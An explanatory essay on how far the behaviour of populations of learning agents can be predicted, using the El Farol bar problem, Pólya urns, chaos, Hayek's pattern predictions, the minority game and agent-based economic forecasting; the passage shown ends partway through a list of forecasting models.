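# Predicting the kinds of behaviour and the particular course of populations of learning agents

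## Levels of prediction for a population of learning agents

The El Farol bar problem is a standard model of a population of learning agents, a group whose members each adjust their behaviour to what the others have done. The economist W. Brian Arthur set it in a bar in Santa Fe. In the usual version, 100 people each decide every week, without consulting one another, whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. They enjoy the night if the bar is below capacity, but would rather have stayed at home if it is crowded. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes each customer as keeping several rules of thumb for forecasting attendance, for example that next week will repeat last week or reverse it. A customer follows whichever rule has done best lately and goes if it forecasts a free seat.

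The general behaviour of this population is easy to predict. When attendance falls below 60, more of the customers' rules lead them to go, and attendance rises. When it exceeds 60, the rules adjust and attendance drops. *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide to a close relative of the model, describes the result as a stationary state in which attendance fluctuates around capacity. This pattern is not enough to predict whether 52 or 67 people will turn up in the fortieth week of the next run.

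Forecasting an attendance of "about 60" takes very little knowledge of the customers. *Shedding light on El Farol* replaces them with "zero-intelligence" agents, simple automata that do not reason from experience, and these also organise themselves around the bar's capacity. Even if each of the 100 people went with probability 0.6, regardless of what had happened before, attendance would average 60 with a standard deviation of about 4.9, and would fall between 55 and 65 in roughly three weeks out of four. De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, use crowds that choose at random as a benchmark. If a learning population's swings are smaller than the random crowd's, the agents are to some degree cooperating to reduce them.

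### Surroundings that consist of other learners

A population of learners is harder to forecast than a population of coin-tossers because each agent's surroundings consist of other agents that are also changing. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out that, as a result, the customers in the El Farol bar problem logically cannot all forecast correctly. A forecasting rule fails when enough customers adopt it, because their decisions change the attendance they are trying to predict. If most of them expect a quiet night, most of them go and the bar is packed, while if most expect a crowd, the bar is half empty.

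*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) models the smallest population of this kind, two learners that repeatedly play rock-scissors-paper against each other and shift towards the moves that have been rewarded. Neither learner represents the game or its opponent. Each registers only its own rewards, which depend on what the other currently does, and that depends on the rewards the other has received. A record of one learner's past play therefore describes how it played against an opponent that has since changed.

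Holland (2014), in a short introduction to complexity, makes this the dividing line between two fields. Complex physical systems have elements with fixed properties, such as atoms. In complex adaptive systems, such as markets and rainforests, the elements themselves change as they adapt to each other, and Holland thinks it unusual for them to converge on an equilibrium even for a moment. (That is probably too strong as a generalisation. Sato and Crutchfield's pair can reach a stable equilibrium when the game is nearly zero-sum, that is, when one player's gain is nearly the other's loss.)

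### Four things to predict

A forecast may describe the *repertoire* of a population of learning agents, which is the set of kinds of behaviour it can show. In the El Farol bar problem, attendance can swing around capacity, but *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar* (Cohen and Restrepo, 2023) also discusses degenerate cases in which attendance is always too high or always too low.

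A prediction may instead aim at the *regime*, the kind of behaviour that the system settles into under given conditions, such as a steady state, a cycle or chaos. Cohen and Restrepo vary one condition, the procedure by which each customer picks the best of the competing rules of thumb. Their evolutionary procedure makes the degenerate cases less likely and the swings smaller, and they attribute the steady state to the variety of rules in use. With Sato and Crutchfield's two learners, changing what one player receives for a tie is enough to turn regular cycles into chaos.

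The *distribution of outcomes* is how often each outcome occurs over many runs of the same system. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states in one run, such as the weekly attendances at El Farol. This division into four levels is a working one, and these names for the levels are not established in the literature. The division is useful because people who disagree about whether a system is "predictable" are often thinking of different levels.

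Holland's comparison with chess illustrates how kinds of behaviour can recur even when the particular course never repeats. A dozen rules generate so many games that no two serious ones are identical, yet pins and forks recur often enough to have names and fill books. But players found these patterns by playing, so the comparison leaves open whether anyone could have listed them from the rules alone.

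There are three views on how much we can predict about a population of learning agents. The first, which draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, is that we can predict only patterns of behaviour. The second is that better models and data will let us predict the particular course a population takes. The third is that nobody can list even the kinds of behaviour in advance.

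### The Pólya urn

One very simple population allows an exact answer at every level. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it together with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The urn represents a population in which each newcomer meets one earlier member at random and copies them. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) recounts how Arthur applied the idea to markets. In this application, if neither of two computers is clearly better, and new buyers choose in proportion to the numbers already in use, each computer's market share changes in the same way as a colour's share of the balls in the urn.

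The first draw is red with probability 1/2. A red draw leaves two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is then red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and raise the red share to 3/4. By symmetry, two blues also have probability 1/3 and lower the red share to 1/4. One draw of each colour, in either order, has the remaining probability of 1/3 and leaves the share at 1/2.

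The same evenness holds after any number of draws. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the proof. Take any particular order of draws with k reds and n − k blues. Its probability is

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

whatever the order, because the same factors appear in the numerator each time, only rearranged. There are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such orders, and the product of the two expressions is 1/(n + 1). Every possible count of red balls is equally likely. As n grows, the share of red in each run settles towards a constant, and over many runs that constant is uniform between 0 and 1: a run is as likely to end between 10 and 20 per cent red as between 50 and 60. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation before they accept that a process can settle down and still have a random limit.

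The regime is certain, since the share always settles, and we know the exact distribution of the values it settles at. For a single run, the best guess at the outset is one half, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Better instruments would not improve this guess, because the starting state of one red ball and one blue is fully known and all the uncertainty comes from draws that have not happened yet.

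Early draws affect the final share more than later ones. When the urn holds N balls, drawing red instead of blue raises the expected final share of red by 1/(N + 1), which is a third for the first draw and about a thousandth once there are 1,000 balls. This is *path dependence*, the lasting influence of early, often accidental, events on where a run ends. Economists who found it in markets called it lock-in.

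A forecast of the final share made late in a run is therefore accurate. If the urn now holds R red and B blue balls, Pemantle's survey gives the exact probabilities for the final red share, which follow a beta distribution with parameters R and B. Its mean is the current red share x, and its standard deviation is √(x(1 − x)/(R + B + 1)). With 7 red balls out of 10, the forecast is 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 14 points. The standard deviation falls to 4.6 points with 70 out of 100, and to under half a point with 7,000 out of 10,000. The lecture notes estimate from five simulated runs that the share settles after about 100 draws. The beta distribution implies slower settling, since at that stage a run at 70 per cent could still quite easily finish at 62 or 78. Even late in a run, when the final share is predictable, the colour of the next ball is still uncertain, with a 70 per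 cent chance of red in these examples.

The notes also prove that the sequence of colours from the urn has exactly the same probabilities as the sequence of heads and tails from a bent coin whose bias was set at random before the first toss, with every bias equally likely. An observer who sees only one run, however long, therefore cannot tell whether early accidents produced the final share or a hidden cause settled it from the start. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as adding extra red balls to the urn early on and watching whether the share changes permanently.

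### Attractors and basins

An *attractor* is a state or set of states that many different starting points lead to. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it. Rain falling on opposite sides of a ridge drains into different rivers, and each river's catchment is its basin. An attractor may be a single resting point, a cycle, or a region within which the motion stays irregular forever.

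The Pólya urn has no attractor in this sense. On average the next draw leaves the share unchanged, and the share settles only because each new ball changes it less than the one before. Suppose instead that each newcomer consults three earlier members and follows the majority. If 60 per cent are red, a majority of the three is red with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, so newcomers are more often red than the population they join, and the share drifts up. At 40 per cent it drifts down by the same amount. Pemantle's survey shows that the share has probability zero of settling at one half, even though the upward and downward drifts balance there. The population ends up at one of two attractors, all red or all blue, whose basins meet at one half. A few chance draws can carry the population over that boundary while it is small, but hardly ever later on.

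If newcomers instead occasionally go against the person they meet, the long-run share in the model no longer depends on early history. In a variant that Bernard Friedman formulated, every draw adds many balls of the colour drawn and a few of the other, and the share converges to one half in every run. Pemantle points out that this holds even when each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, which corresponds to about one dissenter in a thousand newcomers.

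In practice, the share in that 1,000-to-1 urn barely moves towards one half. A draw made when there are T balls multiplies the expected distance from one half by 1 − 2/(T + 1,001), and T grows by 1,001 each time. Multiplying these factors shows that after a billion draws the expected distance is still about 96 per cent of what it was after the first. The theorem gives the correct regime for an endless run, but any run a person could observe would look like lock-in. A claim about what a population "settles into" therefore needs a time scale.

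### Chaos and the prediction horizon

The urn is unpredictable because chance keeps affecting it, but a deterministic system can also be unpredictable. *Chaos* is irregular behaviour of a deterministic system in which tiny differences at the start grow until the runs have nothing in common. A simple example is the rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops whatever stands before the decimal point. Starting from 0.300, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. Starting from 0.301, it runs 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, which is still close to the first sequence. After eight steps, the first run is at 0.8 and the second is at 0.056.

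The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical runs separate. The runs are like two raisins side by side in dough that a baker repeatedly stretches to twice its length and folds over. The gap between the raisins doubles with each stretch until it is as large as the dough allows. Doubling at every step corresponds to an exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. If the exponent is negative, the runs move closer together.

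The exponent sets the *prediction horizon*, the time until the error of a forecast is as large as the variation it was meant to forecast. If the initial error is δ and it grows as δ·e^(λt), where λ is the exponent and t the time, it reaches a tolerance Δ at

T ≈ ln(Δ/δ) / λ.

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive this formula in their review, *Predictability*, and stress that T depends only very weakly on δ and Δ because both are inside the logarithm. For the doubling rule, with a tolerance of 0.3 (about the spread of the numbers themselves), someone who knows the starting number to within 0.001 can forecast about 8.2 steps. Knowing it to within 0.0001 gives 11.6 steps, and to within 0.00001 gives 14.9. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same 3.3 steps, which is ln 10 divided by the exponent. If the error grew in proportion to time, each such improvement would instead multiply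 the horizon by ten. An instrument a million times more accurate than the first would extend the forecast from 8 steps to 28.

The formula gives an estimate because its exponent is an average over very long runs and for vanishingly small errors. Over some stretches, two runs separate faster or more slowly than this average. Large errors may also grow differently. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* defines a growth rate for errors of each size and predicts that the rate will fall as the error grows. If it does, the true horizon is longer than the formula gives.

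Waiting does not help either. Boffetta and colleagues explain that, under fairly general conditions, the exponent is the same for almost every starting point. A forecaster who measures the number afresh at step 10,000, to the same accuracy, gets the same 8 steps as at the beginning. In the urn everything depends on how late the forecast comes:

| Draws or steps already made | Urn: standard deviation of the forecast of the final share | Doubling rule: horizon after a fresh measurement to 0.001 |
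|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 points | about 8 steps |
| 8 | 14 points | about 8 steps |
| 98 | 4.6 points | about 8 steps |
| 9,998 | 0.46 points | about 8 steps |

(After the first row, the urn column supposes a current red share of 70 per cent.)

Path dependence and chaos are separate sources of unpredictability, and they require different evidence. From almost any start, the doubling rule spreads its numbers evenly between 0 and 1, so one long run is enough to show how often each value comes up. A long run of the urn gives only one final share, so learning how final shares are distributed requires knowing the rule or restarting many times. Restarting is seldom possible with a market and never with a whole society. A population may be both path dependent and chaotic, if early accidents decide which basin it enters and the attractor inside is chaotic.

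### Coarse-graining

Much of the success in predicting large populations comes from *coarse-graining*, which means describing a system with fewer, broader variables. It is like looking at a newspaper photograph from across the room, where you can see the face but not the individual dots.

The gain can be measured in another urn model, which Paul and Tatyana Ehrenfest devised to explain the second law of thermodynamics. Twenty numbered balls lie in two urns, and at each step someone picks one of the twenty at random and moves it to the other urn. There are 2²⁰ possible arrangements, a little over a million, and in the long run all of them are equally likely, so a forecast of the exact arrangement does no better than chance. The number of balls in the first urn is much easier to predict. It has 21 possible values, and those near ten correspond to vastly more arrangements than those near zero.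 About 96 per cent of the time, the number lies between 6 and 14.

The trick works so well here because the probabilities for the next count depend only on the current count, not on which balls are in each urn. If the first urn holds k balls, the next count is k − 1 with probability k/20 and k + 1 otherwise. Such a law is harder to find for a population of varied agents. De Martino and Marsili call it "a desperate task" to derive general laws from the details of every individual. They instead treat the agents' differing interactions as if they were random. In the limit of very many agents, some totals and averages are then the same for almost every such set of interactions, and one can calculate them if the agents' rules are simple enough. The method predicts these typical quantities but not the behaviour of individual agents.

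A broader description is not always easier to predict than the detail it replaces. Sato and Crutchfield found chaos in equations that already average over a large number of individual plays. El Farol is an intermediate case. Total attendance leaves out which rules of thumb the customers hold and how well each rule has been scoring, and these determine who comes next week. The total is therefore useful for predicting that attendance will hover around 60, but much less useful for predicting attendance in a particular week, such as the fortieth.

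## The case that only patterns can be predicted

An outsider who counts the customers at El Farol every week learns the attendance but never sees the rules of thumb people use to decide whether to go. Friedrich Hayek thought that anyone who studies a market is permanently in this position. He concluded that economists can predict the general pattern that prices and wages will form but not the particular prices and wages, and that better methods will not change this.

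### Hayek's missing facts

In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), Hayek complained that discussions of scientific method take almost all their guidance from classical physics. He suggested that other sciences may have to proceed differently because their subject matter is different, not because they are less advanced. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he explained the difference using a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In *unorganised* complexity, such as a gas, an observer can use frequencies instead of facts about each molecule. In *organised* complexity, the outcome also depends on which elements are connected, so predicting an individual event requires full information about every element.

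Hayek put markets in the second class. Each participant acts on information that others lack, and the price reflects all of it, but no single observer could gather it. Economists can write equations for a whole economy, and Hayek accepted that these would give the price and quantity of every good if someone knew all the values to put into them. He quoted Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of mathematical economics, who thought it "absurd" to assume that anyone could. He also cited the Spanish schoolmen of the sixteenth century, who held that only God could know the mathematical price.

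The equations are informative even when the values of their parameters are unknown. For example, x² + y² = R² describes a circle around a known centre. Someone who does not know R cannot say where the curve lies, but can say that all its points are equally far from the centre, and two points at different distances would refute this. Hayek called this kind of claim a *pattern prediction*. It describes general attributes of the structure that will form, without saying anything specific about the elements.

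His example was a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew each player's state of attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. Nobody can collect those facts, so we cannot predict it. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one the players are playing and know what kinds of action to expect and what kinds not to.

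### Gaps in the theory

Hayek said in his Nobel lecture that the main difficulty lies in obtaining the facts, not in forming theories. Once the facts were in hand, he thought, computers could easily insert them into the formulae and derive a prediction. The philosopher Scott Scheall finds a second obstacle in Hayek's own principles. In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall (2015) calls the shortage of facts the *data problem* and the second obstacle the *theory problem*. The theory may lack some of the variables or connections that matter, in which case even complete data would not produce a full explanation.

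Suppose that some of El Farol's customers share a car and go only when all of them want to. A model that leaves out car-sharing would get their attendance wrong even if the modeller knew every customer's rules of thumb exactly. In a 1956 essay that Scheall quotes, Hayek gave a reason to expect such gaps when he remarked that hardly any event in society falls within a single discipline. A full theory of an economic event might therefore need parts from psychology or history, and Scheall adds that some of the parts may belong to no existing science.

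Scheall puts predictions on a scale from 0, for a statement that rules nothing out, to 1, for a statement that rules out every event but one. Hayek's pattern prediction, which comes from a complete theory without any data, falls somewhere in between. Adding data moves a prediction up the scale, while leaving variables out of the theory removes part of the pattern and moves it down, until too little is left to predict anything. Scheall also argues that no general principle can rank a rich theory with few data against a poor theory with many. A modeller choosing between a detailed simulation with guessed inputs and a crude one with measured inputs therefore has to try both.

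The theory problem makes patterns harder to predict than Hayek's position suggests. According to Scheall, a complete theory would also have to specify how far the values and connections can change before one pattern replaces another. Someone who lacks this knowledge may predict the right pattern for conditions that no longer hold.

### Weather and climate

Hayek's observer lacks most of the facts. Edward Lorenz showed that an observer who had nearly all of them could still fail to predict what happens, because small errors grow. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reports that in large computer models of the atmosphere a small error doubles every two to four days.

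If errors double every three days, measuring ten times more accurately would add about ten days to the forecast. Lorenz gives a reason why better measurement cannot keep extending the forecast indefinitely. Models and instruments miss the smallest motions of the air, and errors in these reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so they have spread to the larger motions and produce temperature errors of around one degree, however well the forecaster knew the larger motions at the start. The one-degree error then doubles every three days, which would make it eight degrees after nine more days, though growth slows as errors become large. Lorenz puts the absolute limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks. Teaching slides from Colorado State University give a limit of about two weeks.

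Writers on forecasting often credit Lorenz with distinguishing between predicting the next state from the present one and predicting how long-run statistics respond to changed conditions. The Colorado slides quote a common version, that weather is an initial-value problem and climate is a boundary-value problem. But Lorenz's own two kinds of predictability both concern climate, by which he means the statistics of the weather over a long but finite span. A prediction of the *first kind* describes how these statistics will change over time, such as whether the next winter will be colder than normal. A prediction of the *second kind* describes how they would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, and is not directly concerned with the order in which atmospheric states occur.

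At El Farol, a prediction of the first kind would be that average attendance will be higher next year than this year. A prediction of the second kind would be that it will rise to about 80 if the owner adds 20 seats. The second prediction could be right even if nobody can predict attendance in any single week, so it is a natural model for a pattern prediction. It also contains a number, so a pattern prediction can be quantitative.

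Lorenz does not claim that the second kind of prediction is always possible. He calls a system *transitive* if its long-run statistics are the same whatever the starting point, and *intransitive* if two or more sets of statistics are possible and chance may decide which one lasts forever. An intransitive system has several attractors, each with its own climate. An *almost intransitive* system, which falls between the two, keeps one set of statistics for a long time before changing to another. Lorenz mentions a conjecture that the Earth behaves like this, with glacial and interglacial periods as its two climates, but considers it hard to establish.

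He also drew a conclusion he called perhaps unexpected, that the second kind of prediction becomes harder as the first becomes easier. If we can predict a lot about the next ten years from this year's conditions, those ten years are not a fair sample of the long run. A simulation then has to run for much longer than ten years to show how a change in conditions affects the long-run statistics. The same must hold for a population of learners with persistent habits. Someone who tests a new rule by watching such a population briefly may mostly be measuring the habits it started with.

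### El Farol from the inside

The modeller of a simulated population can see everything that is hidden from Hayek's observer. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) calls the customers' rules of thumb *predictors*. Suppose the last five weekly figures were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. The predictor "same as last week" gives 35, "same as two weeks ago" gives 22, "same as five weeks ago" gives 76, and "the mirror image of last week around 50" gives 65. Customers who use either of the first two will go, and those who use either of the last two will stay at home.

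Arthur made up several dozen predictors and gave each customer a random set of 6, 12 or 23 of them. When the predictor in use starts to fail, the customer switches to another in the set but may return to the old one later. The sets never change in these runs.

Average attendance always converged to 60. Arthur explains this by supposing that 70 per cent of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 for a long time. Only about 30 people would then come each week, so predictors that forecast about 30 would be accurate, more customers would switch to them, and attendance would rise. Eventually, on average, 40 per cent of the predictors in use forecast above 60 and 60 per cent below. Individual predictors keep moving in and out of use forever, and Arthur compares them to the trees in a forest whose outline stays the same. Regular cycles do not last, because customers who detect one act on it,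 which destroys it.

The result needs some variety in the predictors. Arthur notes that if every predictor could only forecast attendance below 60, all 100 people would come every week.

A shared forecast also removes variety. If everyone relies on the same number, either everyone goes or everyone stays home, so attendance is 100 or 0 and the forecast is wrong. But everyone could correctly believe that attendance will vary around 60 if each person then went with a probability of about 0.6. Arthur points out that a mixture of this kind is an equilibrium in game theory, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. So at this bar, a prediction of the pattern can still be right after everyone has heard it, unlike a forecast of the exact number.

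This argument does not apply to an outsider who keeps the forecast private. Arthur's simulation involves no chance once he has dealt out the predictors, so anyone who knew all the sets and the first few attendance figures could calculate attendance in the fortieth week exactly. The outsider's obstacle is Hayek's data problem. If there are 36 predictors and each customer holds six different ones, each customer could have any of about 1.9 million sets. Identifying the population's rules, even without matching sets to customers, would take the answers to more than 1,500 yes-or-no questions. One attendance figure between 0 and 100 gives less information than seven such answers, so the outsider would need more than four years of weekly figures, and real customers would probably have changed their habits by then.

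### The minority game

In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced El Farol to a simpler model, the minority game. In every round, each of an odd number N of agents chooses group 0 or group 1, and those in the smaller group score a point. The agents know only which group won in each of the last m rounds, where m is their *memory*.

A *strategy* is a table that lists every possible sequence of m winners and gives a choice for each. It has 2^m rows, so with a memory of three it has eight, from 000 to 111, and there are 2⁸ = 256 different strategies. Each agent receives two strategies at random at the start and always plays the one that would have scored better so far.

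Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, measured how much the size of group 1 fluctuates from round to round. The average is close to half the agents in every version of the game, but the standard deviation, σ, varies greatly. A small σ is good for the population, since it means that the minority is usually only just a minority and many agents score. If 101 agents chose by tossing coins, σ would be about 5. For 101 learning agents, Savit and colleagues found the following:

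| Memory m | 2^m/N | Fluctuations compared with coin-tossing | Can some agents win more than half the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | much larger | no |
| 5 | 0.32 | smaller | no |
| 6 | 0.63 | smallest | yes |
| 16 | 649 | nearly the same | yes |

They then varied the number of agents between 11 and 1,001. To a good approximation, σ²/N depends only on the ratio 2^m/N, which is the number of situations the agents can tell apart divided by the number of agents. σ²/N is lowest when this ratio is near 0.5. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* suggests in a note that similar dynamics may explain the two phases of the Santa Fe artificial stock market, a much more complicated model in which traders evolve their rules.

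The large fluctuations at short memory come from crowding. In a large population with a memory of three, for example, the agents' choices are more or less random the first time the sequence 011 occurs. If group 1 wins, every strategy that gives 1 after 011 gains a point, and agents who have such a strategy tend to use it the next time 011 occurs. Only the quarter of agents whose two strategies both give 0 will then choose group 0. About 75 per cent choose group 1 and lose, and the strategies that give 0 gain a point. The scores are level again, so the third occurrence is close to random. In a population of 101, 75 per cent is about 25 agents more than half, while random choices typically differ from half by about five.

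The record of winners is irregular but not random. With 101 agents and a memory of four, Savit and colleagues found that after any sequence of four winners, groups 0 and 1 were equally likely to win next, so the agents could not use their memory to predict the winner. After some sequences of five winners, one group was more likely to win than the other. An outsider who remembered five winners could therefore forecast the next one better than chance. On the account of crowding just given, an outsider who kept a tally for each sequence could do better still, because the winner after every second occurrence of a sequence tends to be the opposite of the winner after the previous occurrence. This counts against the strictest version of the view, that particular events are wholly unpredictable.

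The curve is also evidence against Hayek's doubts about statistics. It predicts the size of the fluctuations from N and m alone, without any information about who holds which strategy, even though the members of the population all differ and their scores depend on one another. Hayek was right about individual rounds, since predicting those exactly would require that information. His caution also applies to the fluctuations when memory is short. Below a memory of six, σ differed widely between runs with the same N and m, because each run began with a different assignment of strategies. At a fixed short memory, this spread grows in proportion to N, as σ does, so a larger population does not average it away.

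### Explaining without forecasting

Joshua Epstein was an early builder of agent-based models, which simulate many individual agents that follow rules and interact. In his essay *Why Model?* (2008), he defended models that do not forecast, arguing that explaining and predicting are separate aims. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes, but nobody can use it to predict when and where the next one will happen.

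*Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* (Hands, 2018) connects Hayek's position with later work in the philosophy of biology. One of its examples is the Hawk-Dove game, a model in which animals of the same species compete for a resource. The model implies that they will often show restraint instead of fighting to the death. It leaves out differences in fighting ability and much else, so it cannot explain why two particular stags backed away from each other. The philosophers Hands draws on say it still explains the general pattern, because it shows that natural selection acting on individuals is compatible with restraint.

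But fitting a pattern is weak evidence for a model, because many different models may fit the same pattern. In the El Farol problem, Arthur's learners produce an average attendance of 60, and so does a crowd that chooses at random. Someone who knew only the average could not tell whether the customers learn.

As a remedy, the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues, in *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (2005), recommend testing a model against several patterns at once, preferably at different scales. Each pattern may be easy to reproduce, but few models will reproduce them all. Suppose a real bar had an average attendance of 60 with a standard deviation of 12. A model of independent coin-tossers would match the average, but its standard deviation would be only about 4.9, so the modeller could reject it. Data on individuals would narrow the choice further. In Arthur's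 model a customer changes rules after the current one has failed, so a group of customers who never changed their habits would count against the model even if the attendance totals fitted.

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who chairs the investment firm Capital Fund Management, expects less from models than Hayek did. In *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, he argues that even qualitative predictions are hard in an economy. A slight change in one parameter can push a model into a crisis, and the probability of a rare event can depend so sensitively on the parameters that it is unknowable in practice, even for someone who wrote all the rules. He advises against taking the numbers from agent-based models at face value, though other economists use such models for numerical forecasts. He would use them as "all-purpose scenario generators", which reveal possibilities that nobody had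 imagined and the feedback loops that lead to them.

A list of scenarios helps people prepare for a crisis, but Hayek also wanted predictions to rule some outcomes out. A list does that only if its author claims that it is complete. Otherwise, if events take a course that is not on the list, the modeller can simply add it.

### Whether a pattern prediction can fail

Critics can object that pattern predictions are too vague ever to be wrong. Hayek insisted that they can be wrong, and said that his own account of unemployment would be false if, with a constant money supply, a general rise in wages did not lead to unemployment. This rules something out, but the claim leaves open how much unemployment should follow and how soon, so a defender could always reply that the effect is still to come. Hayek also conceded that nobody can measure how far existing wages are from those at which demand would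 equal supply. Scheall defends him by arguing that scientists can protect any theory from an awkward observation with an extra assumption, so a theory is falsifiable enough if it prohibits some events that we could observe. That is a fair defence of the principle, but the wage claim still prohibits too little to be of much use.

El Farol is a better case because a prediction about a pattern failed there. Arthur wrote that he would be surprised if more intelligent, open-ended predictors changed his results qualitatively. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered* (Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline, 1999) tested this. Each of its 100 customers had ten formulas that forecast attendance as a weighted combination of up to ten earlier figures. Every week, each customer made randomly altered copies of these formulas, kept the ten that best fitted the last 12 weeks, and repeated this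 for ten generations before deciding whether to go.

Across 300 runs of 982 weeks each, attendance after the first 100 weeks averaged 56.3, and none of the runs settled around 60. In a typical run the standard deviation was 17.6, more than three times that of a random crowd. If Arthur predicted that attendance averages 60, his prediction failed. If he predicted only that attendance fluctuates somewhere near capacity, it arguably held, but a wide range of results would have fit it. Fogel and colleagues changed both the type of predictor and the way customers acquire new ones. They report no runs with their own formulas held fixed, so their experiment does not show which change produced these results.

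Fogel and colleagues did find another pattern that held. They counted how often each attendance figure followed each other figure, and used these counts to calculate how often every figure should occur in the long run. They then ran the simulation 300 more times and recorded attendance in the last week of each run. The results showed no statistically significant difference from the calculated distribution, so the distribution of outcomes was predictable although the trajectory was irregular. But they had to learn the distribution from earlier runs of the same system rather than derive it from the rules, and nobody can rerun a real economy in this way.

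A pattern prediction is easiest to test when it states where one regime ends and another begins. An introduction to a reprint of Hayek's 1964 essay *The theory of complex phenomena* makes this point about chaos theory, where a claim about the boundary between ordered and disordered behaviour is a claim about particular values, which researchers can check one by one. In the minority game, for example, if fluctuations are smallest when 2^m/N is near 0.5, a population of N = 101 agents should do best with a memory m of about six rounds, and a population of 1,001 with about nine. If the larger population had also done best with six, the prediction would have been wrong, even if every run had looked just as irregular. Savit and colleagues' simulations agree with the prediction. Their artificial agents follow the rules exactly, however, and a group of people could behave differently, for instance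 by inventing strategies that look back further than m rounds.

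## The case that the particular course can be forecast

Lorenz estimated that day-to-day weather cannot be forecast more than a few weeks ahead, but a forecast for tomorrow is still useful. Some economists and social scientists think that chaos and accident also limit how far ahead markets and societies can be forecast, but that most forecasts fall well short of that limit because the models are crude or the data are sparse.

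Repeated measurement is a large part of the case that the particular course can be forecast. Under the doubling rule, any error in the forecast doubles at each step, so a forecaster who knows the starting number to within 0.001 loses track of the sequence after about eight steps. If the forecaster measures again every five steps, to the same accuracy, the error never exceeds 0.032 and the forecaster can follow the sequence indefinitely.

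Totals and averages are also easier to forecast than their parts. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier model that predicted how many Twitter users would pass on a message. Its R², the share of the variation that a model explains, was about 0.34 for single messages and about 0.98 for average predictions against average outcomes. Averaging helps less when the members of a population move together, as in the minority game with a short memory.

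### Data assimilation

*Data assimilation* means correcting a running simulation with new observations. Weather services do this several times a day. A modeller at El Farol could use it to forecast next week's attendance without knowing which rules of thumb the customers hold:

1. Run many copies of the bar on a computer, each with a different guess about the customers' rules.
2. Compare each copy's attendance this week with the number of people who actually came.
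3. Give each copy a weight, larger the closer it came, and use the weights to average the copies' forecasts for next week.
4. Drop the copies with tiny weights, duplicate those with large ones, and alter the duplicates slightly so that they do not all behave identically. Then run every copy for another week and go back to step 2.

Suppose that 52 people came and that there are only three copies. A common choice of weight is e^(−d²/2s²), where d is the copy's error and s is the error to expect even from a good copy, here 5 people. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are:

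| Copy | Attendance this week | Weight | Forecast for next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.77 | 66 |
| B | 60 | 0.23 | 58 |
| C | 70 | 0.001 | 45 |

The plain average of the three forecasts is 56, but the weighted average is 64 because copy A's guess about the customers' rules now has the most weight.

This method is called a *particle filter*. An alternative, the *ensemble Kalman filter*, keeps every copy and moves it towards the observation. If the copies' attendance figures have a variance of 75 and the observation has an error variance of 25, each copy moves 75/(75 + 25), or three quarters, of the way. Moving copies is awkward in an agent-based model, because changing copy B's attendance from 60 to 54 means choosing six customers to keep at home and deciding which of their rules to change.

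Reweighting avoids this problem, but at least one copy has to be roughly right already. El Farol's customers could hold so many different sets of rules that a thousand guesses cover almost none of the possibilities. After a few weeks, nearly all the weight may rest on one copy that matched the attendance figures by luck. The method can still work if many different sets of customers produce much the same attendance, because a copy then only has to resemble one of them.

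### An agent-based forecast of the Austrian economy

In 2009 the economists J. Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley suggested that an agent-based model might one day make useful forecasts of a real economy, though they considered this ambitious. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues present what they believe is the first such model to compete with standard models.

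The model represents Austria at roughly full size. Its version for the end of 2010 has about 8.9 million people and some 600,000 firms in 62 industries. The number of people comes from census data, the number of firms comes from business statistics, and the purchases between industries come from input-output tables. Buyers find sellers partly at random, but firms that are large or charge low prices attract more buyers. Firms and households predict growth and inflation from the latest value of each, and they learn by revising their formula as new figures arrive. They all use the same formula, so their beliefs are less varied than those of the agents in the El Farol bar problem.

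Poledna and colleagues set the model to the recorded state of the economy in each of 39 quarters, from early 2010 to the third quarter of 2019. From each starting point they ran it 500 times for up to 12 quarters and averaged the runs. Restarting in this way is a crude relative of data assimilation, in which new statistics simply replace the simulated economy's main totals. The model had four rivals:

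- AR(1), an autoregression, predicts each quantity from its own last value.
- VAR(1), a vector autoregression, predicts eight quantities together from last quarter's values of all eight.
- VECM, a vector error correction model, adds long-run relationships between those quantities.
- DSGE, a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, is the type that central banks commonly use. Its households and firms plan optimally and understand how the model economy works.

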